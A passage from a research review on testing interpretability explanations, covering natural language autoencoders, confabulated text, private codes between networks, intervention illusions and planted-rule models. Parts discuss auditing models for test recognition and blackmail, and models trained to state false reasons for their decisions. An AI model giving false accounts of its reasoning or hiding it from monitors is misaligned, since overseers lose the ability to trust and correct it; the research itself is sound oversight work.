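| Verbalizer only | 12–50% |

A verbalizer that translated the target model's activations would do well in the first two rows and score zero in the third. Instead, the scores depended on what the verbalizer had learned. Some correct answers in the lower rows could be guesses, because each question in that version of the data had at most ten possible answers. But a verbalizer can only guess from a list of answers it knows, and in the last row the target model had never seen that list.

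Li and colleagues first posted these tests in September 2025, before NLAs existed, and used models with about 8 billion parameters. The results don't show that NLAs fail in the same way, but they do show why it is hard to tell whether they do. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so it has nearly all of the target's knowledge.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, included NLAs and asked whether they help to predict behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts to describe what a short piece of code does. The code had parameters named "max" and "min" that did not act as a maximum and a minimum. After researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

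Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits, some that changed the behaviour and some that didn't. An AI predictor was given the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions didn't improve with access to an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. The result was the same with predictors from three companies and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

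The NLA's text usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but it identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. However, the predictor wasn't allowed to intervene on the target model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such interventions to confirm some of their own findings.

Training models on the measured effects of these edits looks more promising. Karvonen and colleagues found that it made models better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from a different source. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

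### False text that reconstructs well

The reconstruction score is supposed to tie an NLA's text to the activation. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers tested how well it does this by replacing the warm-up guesses with false statements and then running the main training as usual. Another model judged whether the claims in the NLA's text were true of the passage.

| Warm-up statements | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims after warm-up | Plausible claims after training |
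|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA warmed up on false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A likely reason is that even the false warm-up texts usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly. An NLA whose warm-up texts contained only the final paragraph, which is about that token, scored 0.67. A few correct words may therefore be enough for a good reconstruction, whatever the rest of the text contains. Training also made the normal NLA's text less accurate.

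Training did remove some useless material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-up text, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement can still help the reconstructor if it carries some information, so training might keep it.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model that saw only the NLA's text correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the original passage. A second check, against the passage itself, found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the text were unsupported or contradicted.

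In one example, the passage gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text contains three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. But "Gellell" and "Ellzell" share letters with "Grizzell", so the text still carries information about the real name even though it gets the name wrong.

A claim is "unsupported" here if the passage doesn't back it up, even if it is true of the model. For example, a text that named a rhyme the model was about to use would count as unsupported if the word hadn't appeared yet. This can't account for many of the failures, though, because invented names and quotations are wrong.

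When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude, so the trend may depend on the model or on how the judge counts them. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

### Rewarding more than the best guess

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to produce a single best guess. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A text that narrows this to "right or left" is informative, but right and left average to zero, so no single guess does better than before. The expected squared error is 2 with or without the text, so the text earns no reward.

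An alternative, Flow-NLA, mixes random noise into the activation and has the reconstructor recover the original from the noisy version and the text together. If the noisy activation is an arrow halfway between right and up, the text "right or left" is enough to show that the original pointed right. The reward adds up how much the text improves the reconstruction at many levels of noise.

| Target model | Training method | Questions answered from the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per text |
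|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

This is a clear improvement, and the text is almost as useful as before, although on two of the three models it became slightly worse for predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward also increases with anything that helps to predict the activation, so training may still reinforce false wording.

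### Private codes and leaking selectors

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. Paraphrasing the text made little difference to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the text's general topic.

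Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. The verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For instance, "the box is red" could come to stand for a blue box, as long as both networks used it the same way. A separately trained reconstructor could still use the true claims but could make little use of the coded wording.

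Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing NLA texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. They found little sign of any. These tests would catch a code based on word order or odd phrasing, but they could miss one in which "red" stands for blue, because the French translation would still use the word for red.

Networks can share a code without writing any text. Some methods train a selector to pick a few parts of the input and a second network to predict the answer from those parts alone. Good predictions from the second network do not prove that the selected parts contain the reason for the answer, because the selector receives the whole input and can compute the answer itself, then encode it in its choice of parts.

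With the three-input model, the selector could show x1 whenever the answer is yes and x2 whenever it is no. The second network could then get all eight cases right just from which input it received, without using that input's value. A reader would see "x1 = 1" as the reason for every yes, although the model outputs yes in only half of the cases with x1 = 1.

Rerunning the target model exposes this leak. If researchers keep x1 = 1 and draw the other values at random, the answer changes half the time, because the target model does not use the code. The self-explaining networks of Bassan and colleagues need a similar precaution, since a network that picks its own inputs could learn to base its predictions on the pattern of blanks. Replacing the dropped words with random ones is a stricter test than blanking them, because it makes the kept words harder to identify.

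### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a general account of these failures. In its hypothetical example, an NLA's text links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news is the actual explanation, but it could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

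The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and an attribution graph suggested that it reached this answer through a feature for Texas. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. The swap would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong. A reconstruction score can't refute a claim about an activation's role in this way.

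Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA's text changed what the model wrote, so the words matter. The paper accepts this, but argues that the edit shows only that the new words point to a different activation. Steering the model, not the reconstruction score, showed what that activation does. This argument seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat the score as proof of an explanation.

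More troublingly, the paper argues that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use NLAs. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test. The NLA's readings of test recognition fall when researchers make a test more realistic, but they would also fall if the activation only represented that a prompt looked artificial. The paper proposes that NLAs report an activation's identity and its supposed role separately, and mark the role as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test.

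### Making labels do the work

Another way to test an explanation is to use it in place of what it describes. GPT-4 had written labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and half of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the label.

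The original scores were too high because each came from only ten text samples, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not to "2001", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label would nearly always get a perfect score, because "2001" would rarely appear in five random samples.

Huang and colleagues also tested the labels by intervention. If a neuron represents years, changing its value while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their labels implied.

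A sparse autoencoder normally calculates which of its features are active. EleutherAI, a research group, instead used a second language model to predict this from only the text and a written label for each feature. Completely replacing the calculation with these predictions almost destroyed the performance of Gemma 2 9B, the model under study.

One reason is that inactive features far outnumber active ones. The dictionary had about 131,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. With one standard set of labels, the second model recognised 42% of the active features but wrongly marked about 10% of the inactive ones as active, producing about 13,000 false alarms. Even 99.9% accuracy on inactive features would leave about 130 false alarms, compared with 50 active features. When EleutherAI told the model which features were active and asked only how strongly, its answers had a correlation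 of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may write better labels. But a label can be a helpful summary and still be far too vague to replace the calculation it describes.

### What leaving out the second network gains and costs

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it tries to confirm their explanations by independent methods before fully relying on them. This caution fits the evidence, because the explanations are often a useful guide but many of their individual sentences are false.

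A method with no added black box avoids some of these errors because it has no second network whose memories or private codes could end up in the explanation. Readers can check its result directly. Researchers can also use such a method to check a verbalizer. Dingeto gave a small language model extra training so that simple weighted sums of its activations would show whether chosen words were present. These sums ranked true claims above false ones about 95% of the time, even after an adversary had edited the text to get false claims past the reconstruction score.

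The main drawback is that it is harder to discover something nobody already suspected. Dingeto had to choose the words in advance and retrain the target model. Someone investigating the Russian replies could have fitted a weighted sum to detect the user's supposed first language, but only after suspecting that it mattered. Investigators can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a question in advance, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in the auditing game.

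Researchers can recover much of this loss by using a verbalizer only as a source of ideas. For example, once they found the faulty training examples behind the Russian replies, their explanation no longer depended on the NLA's text. Unconfirmed text is weak evidence, and so is the absence of a warning. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer runs than the model's own written output did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from each response.

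## Whether matching the outputs shows that the computation matches

Researchers can compare an explanation's predictions with the target model's outputs whether the explanation is a tree, a circuit or a paragraph from a second network, but they disagree about what a good match proves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports relying on measured agreement, and proposes calling an explanation faithful if it helps people predict the model's answers to similar inputs. Sceptics reply that an explanation can predict well while missing how the model works, and that nobody will notice until the inputs change.

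The sceptics have a point in principle, because the two versions of the three-input model reach identical outputs by different steps. How often this matters in real networks is an empirical question.

### Brackets within brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to match brackets. In a sequence such as "([]{})", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, and the nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets open there. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket and depths of up to 10. They tested the models on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets.

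Each model had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seems to work out the depth at every position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. To decide where to look, an attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (a key). Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

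- Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys, and drops the rest.
- Clustering sorts the queries and keys into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position, where the original spreads it over several.

The first two methods were fitted to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data.

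Keeping four of the 32 dimensions preserved nearly all of the model's predictions on bracket structures that had appeared in training with other bracket types. On new structures, the original model was still almost always right, but the four-dimensional version differed from it considerably. Clustering gave the same pattern. The simplified models kept a coarse feature, whether the depth is odd or even, but blurred finer differences, so their attention tended to fall an even number of positions away from the correct bracket.

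An ordinary held-out test would have revealed this failure. Nearly every long sequence has a unique structure, so almost all the structures in a fresh sample from the training distribution are new. Friedman and colleagues report that such a sample gave nearly the same results as their set of long, unseen structures. The four-dimensional version looked faithful only on a test set of short sequences with familiar structures.

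The original model was right on about 75% of sequences nested more than ten deep, which are a real change of distribution. One-hot attention matched the model well on all the other tests, but was slightly more accurate than the model on these sequences. The original sometimes gives most of its attention to the right bracket but still answers wrongly because it gives too much to others. One-hot attention removes this error, so someone who relied on it would overestimate the model. An SVD version with eight dimensions has the opposite fault, since it fails on some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the model gets right.

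### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained these on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and, among the cases the original model got right, counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently lower on the new languages than on Java.

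The gap was widest for predictions that need precise copying or matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable's name. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend more on nearby text. For repeated words, cutting one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on another language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

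Some shifts produced little or no gap. There was none on Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because in real code the surrounding text also hints at the right bracket. In a third task, which turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no gap on new combinations of a known verb and a small one on longer sequences.

### Why a simplification drops what matters later

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gaps. First, the data used to fit a simplification may lack features that matter on other data, in which case fitting it to more varied data should help. Second, a network may represent an important feature weakly, so that the feature accounts for little of the variation in the internal values. SVD would then drop the feature even if the data included it.

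The three-input model shows how this can happen. Suppose x1 is 1 half the time, and x2 differs from x3 in 95% of the data. The model's two internal values are x1, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the result of comparing x2 with x3, with a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A method that keeps only the direction of greatest variance keeps x1 and fixes the comparison at its average. The reduced model then says yes whenever x1 = 1, which agrees with the original model on 97.5% of inputs.

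A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) shows how a modest shift in the data can expose such an error. The shift mixes the original data with extra inputs from a region where the explanation is wrong. If 20% of the mixture is extra inputs drawn from the 2.5% on which "yes when x1 = 1" fails, agreement falls from 97.5% to 0.8 × 97.5% = 78%, although the model has not changed. The theorem guarantees that a damaging shift exists for any explanation with such a region, but not that it will happen in use.

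Learned dictionaries can lose faithfulness in the same way. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to a small network and then gradually distorted the inputs. The fixed dictionary became steadily less faithful as the distortion grew, while a version that adapted to the new inputs stayed almost as faithful as before. This supports the first of Friedman and colleagues' two reasons, at least for a toy network.

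### High agreement without the extra accuracy

A surrogate can also agree closely with a network yet miss the part that makes the network worth using. Eshbaugh studies this with a linearity score, λ(f), the R² between a network's outputs and those of the best-fitting linear formula.

The score clearly shows when a linear explanation cannot work. Eshbaugh trained a network on the wavy function y = x sin(x) with added noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98 on the task, but λ(f) was −0.01.

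The warning was much weaker for the medical insurance costs, where λ(f) was 0.92. The network predicted actual costs with an R² of 0.87, 0.09 higher than a linear model fitted directly to the data. No linear surrogate could have kept that advantage, because the directly fitted model is already the best linear predictor. The network's advantage therefore lay entirely in the 8% of its variation that the surrogate missed.

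Eshbaugh's surrogate fell a further 0.11 below the direct linear model. If all these scores came from the same data, adding the difference between the two linear formulas to the network's output would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such an easy improvement is hard to believe, so differences in how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models may explain some of the drop.

On California house prices, the surrogate matched the network's outputs about as well for the highest incomes as for the middle ones. But it predicted the actual prices much worse than the network did for middle incomes, and slightly better for the highest incomes, where the network became unreliable.

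### Models with a known rule

Nobody has an answer key for what an ordinary network learned. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made one by training models on rules they had chosen. They fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, and the hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them.

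A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and a third learned only to answer. In one example, a model's true rule depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is off and the estimated risk, but the rule it states depends on the user's authorisation and trust score.

An AI agent then has to predict the model's decisions. It receives ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most versions, the output of one interpretability tool for those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs.

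| What the agent receives besides the ten examples | No stated reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
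| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching refines gradients, and the logit lens translates a layer's internal values directly into likely output words. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

Reading a model's stated reasons beat every internal tool when those reasons were true, but did slightly worse than having only the ten examples when they were false. Gradients and relevance patching helped in all three groups, by roughly 3 to 6 points, while the more elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and 78 experiments trying to improve on relevance patching, and gained only one or two points.

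The tools differ more in how well they identify the fields in the rule. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which penalizes both missed fields and wrongly named ones. Without stated reasons, relevance patching scored 78.4% and the ten examples alone scored 61.6%. In a closer look at the car-buying models, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but no more than about 2% for the logit lens and the autoencoder features. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being examined, whether or not it mattered.

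This result favours weighted inputs, one of the simplest kinds of explanation, over learned dictionaries. But the dictionaries were ready-made ones for Gemma, so they may have missed whatever the fine-tuning added.

### How much internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of an internal tool. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's stated reasons, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictors,

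gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about the answer beyond D, V and X. If it is zero, the tool can't help. If it is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

This explains why tests of internal tools need to control what a model reveals about itself. A tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. But the limit applies to perfect predictors, and the agents are imperfect, so a tool could help an agent by pointing out a pattern already in the ten examples.

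There is evidence that the agents missed such patterns. Zhong and colleagues included a program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and predicts by a vote among them. The program has no access to the model's internals, but it correctly assumes that the rule is a tree. It scored 78.5% on the models that gave false reasons, almost the same as relevance patching's 78.7%. In the other two groups, it trailed relevance patching by about 3 points. Some of the apparent benefit of looking inside the models may therefore come from using the same examples better.

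*Pando* also doesn't directly test computational fidelity. Zhong and colleagues know which fields determine each model's decisions, because they trained the model until it followed the rule on more than 95% of test cases. They don't claim that the model works through the tree question by question, and a tool that recovered the whole rule could still be wrong about the steps the model takes.

### When an edit creates the pathway it seems to find

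Interventions are meant to test the steps of a computation, but changing an internal value can change the output as an explanation predicts even when the model doesn't use that value in the way the explanation claims. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, x. Its three hidden units have the values h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. The input reaches the output only through h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 would affect the output but is always zero.

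Researchers often intervene on a direction, a fixed mixture of units, rather than on a single unit. One such direction mixes h1 and h2 equally. Their average is 0.5 when the input is 1 and 2.5 when the input is 5. Transplanting the second average into the first run adds 2 to both units, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when the input is 5. Normally h1 and h2 contribute nothing to the output, but this result could lead someone to conclude that they carry the input to it.

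Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then starts to say that John gave something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". It does this using a signal for which name came first. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry this signal, then copied its value between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

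| What they transplanted | Average loss of preference for the right name | How often the prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

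The middle column measures log-odds, and a loss above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output on its own, and transplanting the whole layer had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so the researchers don't reject the method. They recommend using it where all of the model's information has to pass, and checking the results in other ways.

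### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop this kind of intervention, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the effects reflect how networks spread information over many units.

They argue that the test for illusions would reject even h3, the unit that really carries the input. In the copying network, they remove the part of h3's direction that the output ignores and transplant only the rest. The output rises from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 for the full transplant.

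This calculation depends on scale. Wu and colleagues use the remaining part of the direction at its length of only 0.45, which weakens the transplant. Stretching it back to a length of 1 removes the problem, because the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does this, but they expect it to make the problem worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 under the same test. The example therefore shows that the test can fail to catch a bad explanation, but not that it rejects good ones.

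Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything in the MLP layer, and point out that the log-odds measure can exaggerate. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a loss of about 50% with no real change in behaviour. But GPT-2 Small was far more confident than that. A loss of that size would reduce a typical preference of 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even if the prediction rarely flips.

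They also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed a larger GPT-2 model's answers about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The criticism seems right, because a direction that only has to produce one known answer is little evidence of how the model stores facts.

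The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment and got flip rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about whether a successful edit reveals something the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues' caution is justified when the goal is to explain the model's ordinary behaviour, because their edit worked mainly by activating a pathway that is nearly inactive in normal use.

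### Internal states that never occur

Allowing only edits that leave the network in a natural state would exclude too much. In the copying network, natural states have the form (x, 0, x). The rule would exclude the misleading edit, which creates (3, 2, 1), but it would also exclude transplanting h3 alone, which creates (1, 0, 5).

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular kinds of intervention produced unnatural states in the network. Some of these states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. Others activate hidden pathways. In one of their examples, adding the average difference between two classes to an input's internal values flips the decision as intended, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. An edit can also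 look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by penalising edits that stray from natural states. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's steps. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map that gives a perfect match exists for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from limited data, so the researchers tried to learn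 some.

The experiments used sentences like the one about Mary and John and language models with up to 410 million parameters. With a flexible eight-layer neural network as the map, the largest model scored almost 100% on intervention tests at every stage of training, even before training began, when its weights were random and it could not do the task. Much of that score must have come from the map, which is an added learned module that nobody can read. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model had been trained, so its result is more informative. But a linear map will miss anything that the network encodes nonlinearly.

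Repeating an intervention test on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, also recommends comparing a trained model with its random starting point. It also says that an explanation should predict when the model will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

### What each test can catch

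The tests catch different errors, so passing one is a poor reason to skip the others.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out inputs | An explanation that fits only the examples used to build it | Errors on rare inputs, and wrong steps that give the right outputs |
| Agreement after a distribution shift | Steps or features that hardly mattered in the familiar data | Errors that the chosen shift doesn't reach, and wrong steps that still give the right outputs |
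| Intervention on internal values | A described step that doesn't affect the output as claimed | Effects that exist only because of the edit or a flexible map |
| A planted rule | A method that overlooks or invents the causes of a decision | Failures on behaviour that nobody planted, and wrong steps that follow the rule |

An auditor who only needs to predict decisions on familiar kinds of input can rely mostly on how often the explanation agrees with the model on held-out data, provided the sample is large and random. An auditor who expects the inputs to change also needs to test agreement on data that have changed in a similar way. Testing a claim about how the model reaches its answers requires interventions, with checks for unnatural states and a random network for comparison. A planted rule tests the explanation method rather than any particular explanation, so it is most useful before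 an audit begins.

### What remains untested on frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current frontier models. Friedman and colleagues' bracket models had two layers, *Pando* used models with 2 billion parameters, and the penalty on unnatural states was tested on models with up to 7 billion. These experiments don't show how fast an explanation of a frontier model diverges from the model when the inputs change.

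Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time and suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger failures. An explanation of a frontier model would have to simplify far more than that. *Pando*'s rules use at most four clearly labelled fields, and its agents could not choose which inputs to try. When the rule used four fields and the models gave no reasons, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in this favourable setting are unlikely to solve harder audits.

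Interventions on a frontier model can also miss a dormant pathway that matters only in certain contexts, and Grant and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every context. Outsiders usually can't intervene on models whose weights are private, so they have to rely on comparing outputs.

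## Whether shorter explanations help the people who read them

People who shorten an explanation usually accept some loss of fidelity because they expect the result to be easier to use. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing the explanation with the network, but to find out whether the explanation is easier to use, they have to test readers on a task, such as predicting the network's next answer or noticing its mistakes.

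### Grouping details and leaving them out

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways to shorten a logical explanation. In one of their examples, a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves and it needs water, which it does if it grows in water or mud. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation can omit that condition. It can also merge growing in water and growing in mud into one condition, "water or mud". Neither change affects the classification of any flower in the set, so output fidelity stays perfect there. The shorter explanation could be wrong about a smooth-leaved flower outside the set.

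In the experiment, 99 online participants read explanations that were full, grouped, trimmed, or both grouped and trimmed. For each subject (flowers, mushrooms and cacti), they studied two explained examples, then classified six new cases with no explanation in view.

People who read grouped explanations were more accurate than those who read full ones, by about 0.9 standard deviations on a rough calculation from the test statistics. People who read grouped and trimmed explanations were also more accurate than those who read full ones, by about 0.7, and answered faster. Trimming alone did not significantly improve accuracy. These results are tentative because three of the four groups had fewer than 20 people, and correcting for all six possible comparisons would leave both accuracy gains just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

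### What longer rules cost in time

Those participants had to remember what they had learned, whereas in the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues the rules stayed on the screen. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed results from 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions. The table shows how much longer a correct answer took after each change.

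| Change | Extra time, food rules | Extra time, medicine rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining concepts separately instead of spelling them out | 7.9 s | 13 s |
| One more repetition of each input condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

New concepts and separate definitions had significant effects in both domains. Extra lines and items had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Going from two lines to ten added about nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24.

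Defining a repeated condition once and then referring to it by name, as programmers usually do, made readers slower. The grouped explanations of Saribatur and colleagues avoided this problem because a group such as "water or mud" is written out as a list of its members and needs no new name.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably slowed them down instead. However, people were both slower and less accurate when they had to say whether a changed input would alter the result than when they had to predict the result.

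### How much a less accurate explanation costs

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, kept the size of an explanation fixed and varied its accuracy. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained one decisive stretch, with a peak for class A or a valley for class B, among random bumps of similar size. For one group, a heatmap highlighted the decisive stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered only part of that stretch.

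Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | Difference from full overlap, in standard deviations | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
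| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, people did little better than guessing, and nobody scored above 75%. The result at 85% overlap is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with a loss of 15 points or with no loss. Even with a perfect heatmap, 28 of 51 people scored below 80%. Some participants described only the highlighted area, not the curve underneath.

This suggests that a simplification can become too inaccurate to be useful for prediction while still looking mostly right. But 70% overlap is not the same as 70% output fidelity. A shifted heatmap also highlights the wrong place, which may do more harm than an incomplete explanation.

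### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed mainly in what they could see of the model.

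People who saw two weights were much better at guessing what the model would predict. A rough calculation from the test statistics puts their advantage over the other groups at about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, even though they had a complete and exact description of the model. These results are some of the best evidence that shorter explanations can help.

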